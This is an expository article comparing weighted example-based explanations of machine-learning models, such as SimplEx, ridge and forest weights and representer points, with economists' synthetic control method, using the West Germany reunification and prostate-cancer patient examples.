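# Explaining Model Decisions by Weighted Past Cases: Lessons from Synthetic Control

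## What is a synthetic control, and what does it share with explaining a decision by past cases?

Example-based methods help people understand a machine-learning model's decision about one input by showing them similar inputs, such as earlier patients who resemble the current one. Many other methods instead score the input's features, such as the patient's age. Some example-based methods also give each earlier case a weight, so that the explanation becomes a weighted average of cases. Economists use the same kind of average, called a synthetic control, to estimate how a war or a treaty affected a single country or region. They have done so since 2003 and have learned a good deal about when the weights are informative or misleading.

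### A patient explained by two others

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) introduced SimplEx, a method of this kind, in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*. They showed ten clinicians one worked explanation, in which a model had predicted that a patient called Joe would die of his prostate cancer. SimplEx explained the prediction using two earlier patients, giving 66% of the weight to Bill, who died of his prostate cancer, and 34% to Max, who survived.

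Joe is the target case, the single input for which we want to explain the model's decision. Bill and Max come from the corpus, the set of past cases that an explanation can use. The corpus can overlap with the model's training data, but it doesn't have to.

The 66% is not Joe's chance of dying. A neural network turns each patient's record into lists of internal numbers before it issues a prediction, and in the prostate cancer model that Crabbé and colleagues describe, the last such list has fifty entries. That list is the patient's latent representation. SimplEx looks for the weights that bring an average of the corpus's latent representations as close as possible to Joe's. Take 66% of each of Bill's fifty numbers, add 34% of each of Max's, and the result approximates Joe's fifty. This is a reconstruction of Joe from other cases. (Other methods extract weights from a model differently.)

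Six of the ten clinicians agreed that the values of the weights were important, and three disagreed. This is weak evidence because it comes from ten people looking at one example, but it suggests that some doctors would read the percentages as well as the names.

### West Germany without reunification

Economists sometimes want to know how a single event, such as a country's reunification or terrorism in a region, affected the economy. They can't observe how the economy would have developed without the event, so they have no direct comparison.

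An older approach is to pick similar places that the event did not affect. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, gives the example of David Card's 1990 study of the Mariel boatlift, which brought many Cubans to Miami in 1980. Card compared unemployment among Miami's natives with the average in four other American cities. Abadie objects that the choice of comparison in such studies often rests on informal claims of similarity. Also, when the candidates are a handful of countries or regions, none of them may be much like the one under study on its own.

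Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal proposed a solution in 2003, in a study of what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. As *Bayesian Synthetic Control with a Soft Simplex Constraint* (2025) recounts, comparing the region with its own past would not have isolated the effect of terrorism, because Spain as a whole went through a downturn at the same time. So they took a weighted average of the other Spanish regions, with weights chosen to reproduce the Basque Country's economic characteristics, and compared its GDP with the Basque Country's actual GDP.

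The example Abadie uses throughout the 2021 article comes from his study with Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's GDP per head. West Germany is the treated unit, the country affected by the event. Sixteen other industrialised countries in the OECD form the donor pool, the unaffected units that may receive weight.

Number the treated unit 1 and the donors 2 to *J* + 1, and let $Y_{jt}$ be the outcome of unit *j* in year *t*. The synthetic control estimate of the treated unit's outcome without the event is

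$$\hat{Y}^{N}_{1t} = \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j\, Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1,$$

where *N* stands for "no intervention". The estimated effect in year *t* is the real outcome minus this figure, $Y_{1t} - \hat{Y}^{N}_{1t}$. A weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one is a convex combination. The weights stay the same from year to year, while the donors' outcomes change.

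The weights come from a fitting problem. Let $X_1$ list *k* characteristics of the treated unit that help to predict the outcome, and let $X_0$ hold the same characteristics for the donors, one column each. Abadie and Gardeazabal chose the weights $W$ that minimise the distance

$$\lVert X_1 - X_0 W \rVert = \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{k} v_h \,\big(X_{h1} - w_2 X_{h2} - \dots - w_{J+1} X_{h,J+1}\big)^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

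For each characteristic, this takes the gap between the treated unit and the weighted average of donors, squares it, and multiplies it by a constant $v_h$ that reflects how much that characteristic matters. It then sums the results and takes the square root. The simplest choice of $v_h$ puts every characteristic on the same scale. A more careful choice is to split the years before the event into an earlier and a later period, fit weights on the earlier period, and keep the $v_h$ whose weights best predict the outcome in the later period. None of these steps uses outcomes from after the event.

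For West Germany, the fitting gave Austria a weight of 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11, the Netherlands 0.09, and the other eleven countries zero. Abadie compares the characteristics of this composite with those of two simpler alternatives, the plain average of all sixteen donors and the single most similar country, Austria.

| Before reunification | GDP per head | Trade openness | Inflation rate | Industry share | Schooling | Investment rate |
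|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 15,809 | 56.8 | 2.6 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 27.0 |
| Synthetic West Germany | 15,802 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 34.4 | 55.2 | 27.0 |
| OECD average | 13,669 | 59.8 | 7.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 | 25.9 |
| Austria | 14,817 | 74.6 | 3.5 | 35.5 | 60.9 | 26.6 |

The OECD average is more than 2,000 dollars too low on GDP per head and far too low on schooling. Austria is closer on both but depends much more on trade. The composite is within seven dollars on GDP per head and within half a point on everything else except inflation, where it is no closer than Austria alone.

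The match in GDP before reunification is stronger evidence than the table. Synthetic West Germany follows the real country's GDP closely from 1960 up to reunification, even though the fitting used only one GDP figure, the average for 1981 to 1990. Abadie attributes this to GDP moving together across the OECD countries. The close match gives some reason to think the composite would have kept tracking West Germany after 1990 without reunification. After reunification, the real West Germany's GDP falls below that of its synthetic counterpart, and the gap is the estimated cost of reunification.

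### The convex hull

A weighted average of past cases can exactly reproduce a country or patient only if its characteristics lie within the convex hull of those cases. *Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods* (Konstantinov, Kozlov and colleagues, 2024) defines the convex hull of a set of points as the set of all their convex combinations. For example, if three past cases are plotted by two characteristics at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), their hull is the triangle with those corners, including its interior.

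A new case at (1, 1) falls inside the triangle, and half of the case at the origin plus a quarter of each of the others reproduces it exactly. A new case at (3, 3) falls outside, so no weights reproduce it. The nearest point of the triangle is (2, 2), halfway along the sloping side, which is an equal mix of the cases at that side's two ends, with zero weight on the case at the origin. The residual is the distance between the target case and the best convex combination of the corpus, here about 1.4.

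The same geometry explains why eleven countries received no weight in synthetic West Germany. Six characteristics give the space six dimensions, and in that space West Germany lies just outside the donors' hull. If it were inside, the first two rows of the table would be identical. Because West Germany is outside, its closest match is a point on the hull's surface, and only the countries at the corners of that part of the surface receive weight. Abadie gives the general rule that, if a unit lies outside the hull and the donors have no special alignments, the number of non-zero weights cannot exceed the number of characteristics. Here the limit is six, and five countries receive weight.

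### Why economists want to read the weights

Much of Abadie's case for synthetic control rests on transparency. Linear regression can also be written as a weighted sum of the donors' outcomes, but its weights may be negative, which lets it match the treated unit's characteristics perfectly even when the donors are nothing like it, without any warning to the reader. A synthetic control can fail to match those characteristics, and the table shows the mismatch. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller advise against using the method when the mismatch is large.

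The short list of countries also helps, because a person who knows the five countries can question their weights. Abadie gives an example. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands are small neighbours of West Germany and together have 0.62 of the weight. If reunification hurt them too, because West German demand and investment went to East Germany instead, then synthetic West Germany is poorer after 1990 than it should be, and the estimated gap understates how much poorer reunification made West Germany. The fit before 1990 could not have revealed this problem. Finding it requires seeing which countries were used and knowing something about them.

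Abadie also contrasts synthetic controls with the lasso, a statistical method that sets many coefficients to zero to improve prediction. Lasso users often have no interest in interpreting the remaining coefficients, but the weights in a synthetic control help researchers judge the estimate by showing which units contribute to it and how much. *Targeted Synthetic Control Method* (2026) adds a machine-learning correction to the weights but keeps the estimate a weighted combination of observed outcomes, so readers can still interpret each weight as a unit's relative contribution.

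Here, "contribution" means weight in an average, not causal influence. Austria contributes 42% of the average, but nobody would conclude that it caused 42% of West Germany's prosperity. It is easier to conclude mistakenly that Bill's record caused the prediction for Joe, because that record may well have been in the model's training data.

### Matching the parts

Neither Abadie nor Crabbé and colleagues set the two methods side by side. The correspondence below is an inference from their definitions.

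| Synthetic control | Explanation by past cases |
|---|---|
| Treated unit (West Germany) | Target case (Joe) |
| Donor pool (sixteen OECD countries) | Corpus (earlier patients) |
| Predictors (GDP, inflation, schooling and so on) | Latent representation |
| Weights on donors | Weights on corpus cases |
| Distance left after fitting | Residual |
| Donors' outcomes after the event | Model's outputs for the corpus cases |
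| Estimate of an outcome that nobody observed | Reconstruction of an output already known |

The mathematics in the upper rows is almost the same for both methods. SimplEx minimises the Euclidean distance between the target's latent representation and a convex combination of the corpus examples' representations, which is the synthetic control fitting problem with every $v_h$ set to one. Results that depend only on this geometry should carry over, including those about targets inside and outside the convex hull.

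The analogy is weaker for the predictors. An economist picks them and each has a name, so a critic can see that synthetic West Germany matches the real one poorly on inflation and can ask whether inflation matters. The fifty numbers in Joe's latent representation come from training and generally have no names. A doctor can learn how far the reconstruction is from Joe's representation, but can't tell from the numbers in what respect they differ. This loses part of the transparency that Abadie values. The doctor can still look up Bill and Max and judge whether they are sensible comparisons for Joe, much as an expert on Austria can judge whether it is a sensible comparison for West Germany.

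The explainer's problem also involves no event that affected Joe but not Bill and Max, so the economists' rule that the event must not affect the donors has no obvious counterpart.

### What stays unobserved

The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is whether the target number is already known. The synthetic control estimates a number nobody can observe, the GDP West Germany would have had without reunification. An explainer doesn't need to estimate its target, because the model has already made its prediction for Joe.

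A good match is therefore much weaker evidence for a SimplEx explanation than for a synthetic control. The synthetic control followed West German GDP through years that were not used to fit it, which it could have failed to do. SimplEx applies to models whose last step, from latent representation to output, is linear (apart from a final rescaling into probabilities). If an average of cases comes close to Joe's latent representation, the same average of the model's outputs for those cases has to come close to Joe's output. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the error in the output is at most the residual times a constant that depends on the model. Since a good fit guarantees this agreement, the agreement is not separate evidence that the explanation is right.

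Nobody has observed why the model produced its output for Joe. Suppose the model had relied on something medically irrelevant, such as a clerical code that was associated with high mortality in its training data. Patients with that code could end up with similar latent representations. SimplEx would then select them, and their average would reproduce Joe's output just as well. A doctor reading the names and percentages would still have to guess what the patients had in common.

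Crabbé and colleagues partly fill this gap with further scores that estimate how much each feature of a corpus patient adds to or takes away from the resemblance. Nine of the ten clinicians agreed that it was important to know this, while six said the same of the weights. The weights do show where the model places Joe among patients the doctor can look up, which the doctor could not otherwise see. That is close to the purpose of SimplEx, which is to help people understand latent representations.

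A reader can, however, turn the explanation back into a synthetic control without noticing. The reconstruction averages the *model's outputs* for Bill and Max, but a doctor is likely to think about what *happened* to them. Six of the ten clinicians agreed that if Bill had not died of his cancer, this would cast doubt on the death predicted for Joe. This reasoning uses the actual outcomes of past patients to judge the likely outcome of a new one, which nobody has yet observed. Crabbé and colleagues encourage it as a way for doctors to anticipate a model's mistakes. It may be a good use of the weights, but it forecasts what will happen to Joe instead of explaining the model. It therefore faces all the problems economists face with synthetic controls, including whether patients the model treats as similar also have similar outcomes.

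### Has anyone made the comparison before?

Five searches of preprints and the wider web found no paper that compares explanation by weighted cases with synthetic control, though such a small search could easily have missed one. Konstantinov and colleagues, who build explanations from convex combinations of a target's nearest neighbours, review earlier work on explanation methods, convex hulls and duality but do not mention synthetic control.

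The SimplEx paper comes closer. Its reference list includes four works on synthetic control and related methods, among them Abadie's 2021 article, but its text never cites them. A bibliography file shared with another project would explain this. Two of the four people who wrote the paper, Zhaozhi Qian and Mihaela van der Schaar, also worked on *SyncTwin*, which appeared the same year and is the closest link between the fields. *SyncTwin* learns a representation of each patient from the record before treatment, then builds a "synthetic twin" whose representation closely matches the patient's. Like SimplEx, it fits weights in a learned representation. But it uses them as economists do, to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment, and does not try to explain a model.

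*SyncTwin* estimates an effect, so it can be shown to be wrong when the true effect is known. *Balanced Twins* (2026) reports a test on placebo data, in which the experimenters assigned the treatment artificially and left the outcomes unchanged, so the true effect was zero. *SyncTwin* estimated a large positive effect, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The paper presents this test alongside a rival method, which gave an estimate near zero on the same data. The test covers a single constructed dataset.

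## How are weights on past cases obtained from a model?

SimplEx explained an already trained cancer model's prediction for Joe by searching for the mix of patients' latent representations closest to his. Some other models need no search because their predictions are already weighted sums of past outcomes, or can be rewritten that way with a few lines of algebra, so an analyst can read off the weights. The two methods can give the same cases very different weights, and weights read off from a model can be negative.

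### Fitting the weights afterwards

SimplEx needs a model that splits into two parts. The first part, *g*, turns an input *x* into its latent representation, $h = g(x)$. The second part, *l*, is linear, meaning it multiplies *h* by a fixed table of numbers to give the output. The softmax, which rescales this output into probabilities, comes after both parts. In the prostate cancer model, *g* turns 26 input values into 50 numbers, and *l* turns those into two scores, one for each possible outcome.

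Averaging the patients' raw records would not work. Take a made-up patient whose age, blood results and so on lie 66% of the way from Max's to Bill's. Because *g* is not linear, the model's output for this patient need not lie 66% of the way from Max's output to Bill's. After *g*, though, only the linear step remains, and for any weights $w^c$ on corpus cases *c*,

$$l\Big(\sum_c w^c h^c\Big) = \sum_c w^c\, l(h^c).$$

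Weights that reproduce Joe's latent representation therefore reproduce his scores as well. The search for them runs as follows:

1. Pass the target case and every corpus case through *g* and store the results.
2. Start with equal weights on all the corpus cases.
3. Compute the weighted average of the corpus representations and its squared distance from the target's representation.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that shortens the distance, keeping them positive and their sum at one.
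5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the distance stops falling, then report the weights and the remaining distance, which is the residual.

Geometrically, this finds the point in the corpus's convex hull nearest to the target, called the projection of the target onto the hull. The procedure never sets a weight to exactly zero. To get a short explanation with *K* cases, Crabbé and colleagues add a penalty that pushes all but the *K* largest weights towards zero.

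The weights can be used to average the model's scores, but not the probabilities a doctor would see. Suppose Bill's score for death exceeds his score for survival by 4, which the softmax turns into a 98% probability of death, and Max's difference is −1, which gives 27%. (These numbers are invented.) With weights of 66% on Bill and 34% on Max, Joe's difference is 0.66 × 4 − 0.34 × 1 = 2.3, which gives a probability of 91%. Someone who averaged the two probabilities instead would get 74% and might conclude that the explanation was wrong.

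SimplEx also measures how much each of the patients' features contributes to the resemblance. It moves in a straight line from a reference patient with average values to Bill's record, and adds up how far the change in each feature shifts the latent representation along the way. A feature's score is positive if its shift points toward Joe's representation and negatively signed if it points away. When each score is multiplied by its case's weight, the total over all features and cases is one.

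Crabbé and colleagues tested these feature scores on images of handwritten digits. They blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in a corpus of 500 images and measured how much worse the corpus then reproduced a target. When they blacked out only a few pixels, their scores worsened the reproduction more than Integrated Gradients, an established way of scoring features. The two methods did about equally well when they blacked out many pixels.

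### How many cases does a good fit need?

A simpler way to get weights is to take the *K* corpus cases nearest to the target in latent space and average them, either equally or with more weight on closer cases. But the nearest cases may all lie on the same side of the target. If the target is at 5 on a line and the corpus cases are at 1, 6 and 7, the two nearest average 6.5. Putting 80% of the weight on the case at 6 and 20% on the case at 1 gives exactly 5.

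Crabbé and colleagues compared SimplEx with such averages on two tasks. The first was to predict whether a patient with prostate cancer would die of it. They drew a balanced subset of 42,000 patients from the records of 240,486 Americans with the disease, of whom 93.8% had survived or died of something else. They trained a small network on 35,700 of the subset and kept the other 6,300 for testing. The network was right 85 to 86% of the time. The corpus was 100 training patients chosen at random. The second task used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. They ran each experiment ten times.

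They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the tested method's sum of squared errors to that of a baseline that gives every test case the same average answer. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline scores below 0.

SimplEx scored close to 1 on both tasks for the latent representation and the output, although the output was generally easier to match. Its accuracy rose with the number of cases and levelled off at about five. The nearest-neighbour averages peaked at a small *K* and then got steadily worse, because a larger *K* forces the average to include cases that have little to do with the target. SimplEx can give such cases weights near zero.

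If it runs to the end, an unrestricted SimplEx search cannot fit the latent representation worse than the neighbour averages do, because each average is itself a convex combination of the corpus and therefore one of the search's options. That five patients out of a hundred nearly suffice is more informative than SimplEx's better fit. Both networks are tiny by current standards, with fifty numbers in the last hidden layer, and a larger model might well need more cases. Crabbé and colleagues also tried weights proportional to influence scores, which estimate the effect of removing a training case, and found that these reconstructed the digit model's representations poorly.

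### Weights inside a linear model

Economists who forecast inflation or growth usually explain a forecast by how much each predictor, such as interest rates or oil prices, contributes to it. In *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) explain it by past dates instead, showing that several common kinds of model produce forecasts that are weighted sums of past outcomes. For ordinary linear regression this is an old result. As Geertsema and Lu (2023) note in *AXIL*, the weights are the rows of the regression's "hat matrix", which statisticians were already studying in the 1970s.

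Ridge regression is the simplest case to derive. Let the table *X* hold *N* past cases, one per row, with *P* features each, and let *y* list their outcomes, with everything on a standard scale centred on zero. Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution is

$$\hat\beta = (X'X + \lambda I_P)^{-1} X'y,$$

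where $X'$ is *X* with rows and columns swapped and $I_P$ is the identity matrix of size *P*. The forecast for a target with features $X_j$ is $X_j\hat\beta$, a sum over features. To turn it into a sum over cases, note that

$$(X'X + \lambda I_P)\,X' = X'(XX' + \lambda I_N),$$

since both sides multiply out to $X'XX' + \lambda X'$. Multiplying from the left by the inverse of the first bracket and from the right by the inverse of the last gives

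$$X'(XX' + \lambda I_N)^{-1} = (X'X + \lambda I_P)^{-1}X'.$$

The right-hand side appears in the formula for the coefficients, so the forecast becomes

$$\hat y_j = X_jX'(XX' + \lambda I_N)^{-1}y = K_j(K + \lambda I_N)^{-1}y = w_j\,y.$$

The weights are $w_j = K_j(K + \lambda I_N)^{-1}$, where $K_j = X_jX'$ measures the target's similarity to each past case by the inner product of their features, and $K = XX'$ contains the same measure for every pair of past cases. The inverse corrects for overlap among the past cases, so that ten near-copies of one case share its weight. A larger λ pulls all the weights towards zero. Writing the regression in terms of these weights does not change its forecast.

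A small example shows how these weights differ from SimplEx's. Suppose there is one feature and two past cases, Anna with a feature value of 1 and an outcome of 3, and Ben with −1 and −3. The target has a feature value of 1. A convex fit puts 100% on Anna and predicts 3. Ridge regression with λ = 0 puts +50% on Anna and −50% on Ben, and also predicts 3, since 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × (−3) = 3. The regression assumes a linear relationship between feature and outcome, so Ben's low outcome at −1 counts as evidence for a high outcome at 1. Ben gets a negative weight even though the target lies within the range of the data and matches Anna exactly. The weights also sum to zero, so they can't be read as percentages of a whole.

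Ridge weights also apply to the actual outcomes of the past cases, not to the model's outputs for them. A doctor using a ridge regression would therefore be right to think about what actually happened to Bill and Max.

Kernel ridge regression handles curved relationships by replacing the inner product in the same formula with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert X_i - X_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards zero with distance. A small width σ makes it fall quickly, so a few close cases get most of the weight, while a large σ spreads the weight out.

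Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied these tools to US inflation in the second quarter of 2021, when it was unclear whether the rise in prices would last. Ridge regression, boosted trees and a standard neural network gave weight to the years before the pandemic and forecast inflation slightly above 2%. Kernel ridge regression put much more weight on 1974 to 1986, and a neural network with some economic theory built in drew heavily on the two inflation surges of the 1970s. It is easier for an economist to argue about whether 2021 resembled 1974 than about one coefficient among 150 for variables that move together.

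This works because macroeconomic data have few cases, each with a date that an economist recognises. The training sample for inflation had 235 quarters. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concede that the approach is not useful for some large datasets without a time order. For the cancer data, readers would see up to 35,700 weights on people they do not know, many of them small and some negative.

### Neural networks

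A neural network with a linear last layer amounts to a linear regression on its own last hidden layer. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore extend the ridge formula to such networks by running a separate ridge regression, using the last hidden layer's values for all past cases as the features *X*. The inner products in $K_j$ then measure similarity in latent space.

The match with the network is not exact, because training usually stops before the last layer reaches its best fit, and other safeguards against overfitting also keep it slightly away from that fit. Stopping early affects a linear layer in much the same way as a ridge penalty, so a suitable λ can imitate it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues choose the λ whose forecasts are closest to the network's on new data, which takes under two seconds for samples of their size. They report that the ridge regression always replicates the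 network with more than 99% accuracy. The method applies to any architecture with a linear output, including the transformers behind current language models, but their experiments used much smaller networks, with three hidden layers of 400 units.

SimplEx uses the same hidden layer but can produce different weights, as Anna and Ben show. The algebra above implies that the ridge weights will usually also reproduce the target's latent representation closely when there are more past cases than hidden units and λ is small. But ridge spreads positive and negative weights over the whole training set, whereas SimplEx gives positive weights to only a few cases. Abadie's contrast between regression and synthetic control rests on the same difference. Applying it to explanations of neural networks is an inference that neither Crabbé and colleagues nor Goulet Coulombe and colleagues draw.

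The method can't recover weights from models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, as Joe's does, and many important decisions involve such outcomes. These models are trained on a different measure of error, for which no formula separates the past outcomes from the features. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues can then recover only contributions, meaning how much each past case adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, the unbounded scale that the model converts into a probability. A contribution's size in percentage points of probability depends on the order in which one adds up the cases, because the same step in log-odds moves a probability of 50% much further than one of 95%.

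### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions into groups called leaves, and predicts for a new case the average outcome of the past cases in the same leaf. The weight of past case *i* for target *j* is therefore

$$w_{ji} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ is in the target's leaf in tree } b\,]}{\text{size of that leaf}},$$

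where *B* is the number of trees and the numerator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forest has two trees, and the target shares its leaf with four past cases in one and two in the other. A past case in both leaves gets half of ¼ + ½, or 37.5%. A case that appears only in the larger leaf gets 12.5%. (Standard forests train each tree on a random resample in which some cases appear more than once, and the weights then have to count the repeats.)

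Forest weights are never negative and sum to one, so every forest prediction is a convex combination of past outcomes. This also holds when the forest predicts a yes-or-no outcome, so forests are an exception to the gap for classification. Synthetic control weights have the same form, but an economist chooses them so that the weighted average of the donors matches the treated unit. Forest weights come from counting shared leaves, so the weighted average of the past cases' features need not match the target's. An auditor could still compute that average and compare it with the target's features, as Abadie does for West Germany. This proposal is an inference from the two formulas.

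Boosting also adds up trees, but it builds them in sequence, and each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. Fitting errors in this way can give past cases negative weights. Take three past cases with outcomes A = 10, B = 8 and C = 1. The first tree groups A with B and leaves C alone, so it predicts 9, 9 and 1, and the errors are +1, −1 and 0. The second tree leaves A alone and groups B with C, whose errors average −0.5. A target that lands with C in the first tree and with B and C in the second gets a prediction of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In terms of the original outcomes, this is C + ¼B − ¼A, so case A has a weight of −25%. The prediction is also lower than any outcome in the data, which cannot happen with a forest.

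Geertsema and Lu worked out how to track such weights exactly through hundreds of trees. In practice, boosting adds only a small fraction of each tree's prediction. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that the negative weights in their applications were so small that the weights were practically comparable to a forest's.

In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) combines trees with simple linear steps in one boosting procedure, because economic series often depend almost linearly on their own recent past. In the version that alternates between trees and linear steps on a fixed schedule, he splits each past date's weight into a linear part and a tree part. A reader can then see whether the weight on 2008, for example, comes from linear extrapolation or from trees that put 2008 in the same group as the current case.

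### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, found a decomposition that does cover classification. It writes the network's scores, before the softmax, as a sum over all *n* training cases:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\; g(x_i)^\top g(x), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\big(z_i - f(x_i)\big).$$

The product $g(x_i)^\top g(x)$ measures the similarity between training case *i* and the target in latent space. The factor $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the trained model's error on case *i*, which is the true label $z_i$ minus the predicted probability $f(x_i)$. Yeh and colleagues call training cases with positive values excitatory, because they raise the score for a class, and those with negative values inhibitory.

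The values are not shares of a whole, and they tend to be larger for unusual cases. If the model gives one training patient a 99% probability of the correct outcome and another 60%, the second patient's factor is forty times as large. A textbook case like Bill could therefore count for almost nothing, even if a borderline patient with a similar representation counted for a lot.

The formula holds only if the model was trained with a penalty of strength λ on the last layer's coefficients, and until the error could fall no further. For this reason, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the method could be classed as built into the model rather than applied afterwards. The penalty can lower accuracy. Crabbé and colleagues had to include it to make their comparison, and their digit classifier then reached 94 to 96% accuracy instead of more than 99%.

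The representer formula did extremely badly in that comparison, with an $R^2$ for the output of about −7 on the digits and about −66 million on the cancer data. The spread across the ten runs was almost as large as the scores. Crabbé and colleagues offer two explanations. The theorem requires a sum over the whole training set, but they summed only over the corpus. It also requires training to have fully converged, which deep networks rarely achieve.

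The size of λ probably explains why the cancer score is so much worse, though Crabbé and colleagues do not discuss this. The formula divides by 2λ, so any errors that fail to cancel are multiplied by 50,000 in the cancer model, where λ was 0.00001, and by 5 in the digits model, where λ was 0.1. The results show that the formula fails on a small corpus, which it was never meant for, but they are weak evidence of how well it works on a full training set.

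Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, confirm that short lists are a problem for this method. They measured faithfulness as the share of test cases for which the explanation and the network pick the same class. On their four small datasets, faithfulness was low when they fitted a representer-style explanation with few examples to a network that was already trained. It was high when they trained the network and the explanation together, with a penalty on the number of examples, and the network stayed about as accurate as one trained normally.

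This is consistent with SimplEx's success with five cases, because SimplEx picks a new handful for each target, while Iwata and Yoshikawa use one short list of examples for every prediction the network makes.

### Models that predict by weighted cases

Another option is to build the weighted average into the model, so that there is nothing left to reconstruct. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, replace the softmax at the end of a network. Their network still turns each input into a latent representation *h*, but the probability of a class is now the weighted share of training cases with that label:

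$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\; e^{-\lVert h - h_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert h - h_i\rVert^2}}.$$

A training case at distance 0 from the target gets a raw weight of 1, one at distance 1 gets 0.37, and one at distance 2 gets 0.02. These raw weights are then divided by their total, so the final weights are positive and sum to one. The network learns to place its inputs so that the weighted average predicts well.

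On eight of nine datasets of tables, images and texts, the accuracy of these classifiers was within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary network of the same size. On the ninth it was 1.4 points lower. Training took about 50% longer per pass through the data.

The full explanation includes every training case, which is too many to read. Card and colleagues therefore checked how often the five nearest cases give the same answer as the full sum. The answers matched for 97% of clothing images, but only 87% of Amazon reviews and 77% of cases in a table with seven classes, where using a hundred cases raised the figure only to 83%. A short list is therefore an approximation whose quality depends on the task. Card and colleagues acknowledge that the weights do not explain why the network placed two cases close together.

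In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) leave the trained network unchanged and feed the output of its last hidden layer to a simple classifier, such as nearest neighbours or a decision tree, which makes the decision. They tested this on detecting toxic language and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With nearest neighbours, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for all three language models. Decision trees sometimes did worse, and with two of the models they missed noticeably more of the toxic statements.

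Su and colleagues also wrapped four larger language models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven or eight billion parameters. The wrapped versions classified far better than the language models alone, though the wrapper's labelled examples may account for much of that gain. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small next to today's. The method also requires access to a model's hidden layers, which companies do not normally give to users of their strongest models. It covers only decisions among fixed labels, and not a paragraph written by a chatbot, for which the past cases have no common set of outcomes to average.

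More recently, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, asked which hidden layer to use. They trained an image network with twenty convolutional layers, took the *k* training images most similar to a target at a given layer, gave each a weight of 1/*k*, and predicted the most common label among them. The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of images, for which they recommend ten. On a dataset of animals and vehicles, predictions using layer 16 or 19 were as accurate as the original network's, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15.

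The choice of layer also changed which past images counted as similar. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the early layers returned images with similar colours, regardless of subject. The middle layers returned cars with a similar front, and the deepest layers returned vehicles in general, some of which looked nothing like the target.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that explanations fit the network, though Dong and colleagues present it as evidence for theirs. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on a fifth of all cases if they make their mistakes on different cases. Iwata and Yoshikawa's measure, the share of cases on which the two agree, would be a better test. Su and colleagues state that a wrapper and the network inside it can reach different decisions, and that their explanations apply only to the wrapper. If a hospital relies on the original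 network, a nearest-neighbour explanation may describe a decision that the network did not make.

| Method | What the weights multiply | Negative weights? | Whose prediction they reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplEx | The model's scores for corpus cases | No | The original model's, approximately |
| Ridge and kernel ridge regression | Past outcomes | Yes | The model's, exactly |
| Ridge regression on a network's last hidden layer | Past outcomes | Yes | The network's, with over 99% accuracy |
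| Random forest | Past outcomes | No | The forest's, exactly |
| Boosted trees | Past outcomes | Yes, usually small | The model's, exactly |
| Representer points | Similarity to training cases | Yes | The network's, under strict conditions |
| Deep weighted averaging classifier | Past labels | No | Its own, exactly |
| Nearest neighbours on a hidden layer | Past labels | No | Its own, which may differ from the network's |

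### What people make of these explanations

Evidence on whether case-based explanations help people is mixed. Crabbé and colleagues cite an experiment in which people often found examples more insightful than scores for features. Su and colleagues cite several studies in favour of examples, and three in which people preferred other kinds of explanation. They object that none of the case-based systems in those three studies gave faithful explanations. It isn't obvious that faithful explanations would have changed the result, since a user who cannot see how a model works can hardly tell whether an explanation is faithful. Su and colleagues have not yet tested their own system on users.

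*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, that the selected examples are often too alike. When a filter correctly marked one message as spam, a standard influence-based method returned four very similar spam messages. A user would learn that similar texts were spam, but not what separates spam from other messages under the filter. *AIDE* therefore adds contrasting cases, chosen according to whether the user thinks the prediction is right, wrong or ambiguous. Nematov and colleagues evaluated it partly through a user study and report that it overcomes the limitations of earlier methods. *AIDE* doesn't combine its examples into a weighted average, so its results don't show whether people benefit from seeing percentages.

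The ten clinicians who saw Joe's explanation rated a series of statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Six called the values of the weights important. Five agreed that setting the weights equal would lose valuable information, three were neutral and two strongly disagreed. Four agreed that clinicians should be able to choose the patients in the corpus, which is one of the main advantages claimed for SimplEx, while five disagreed, including three who disagreed strongly.

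Crabbé and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether the explanation improved anyone's judgement. They also did not ask the clinicians what they thought the 66% meant, so some of those who valued the number may have read it as Joe's chance of dying.

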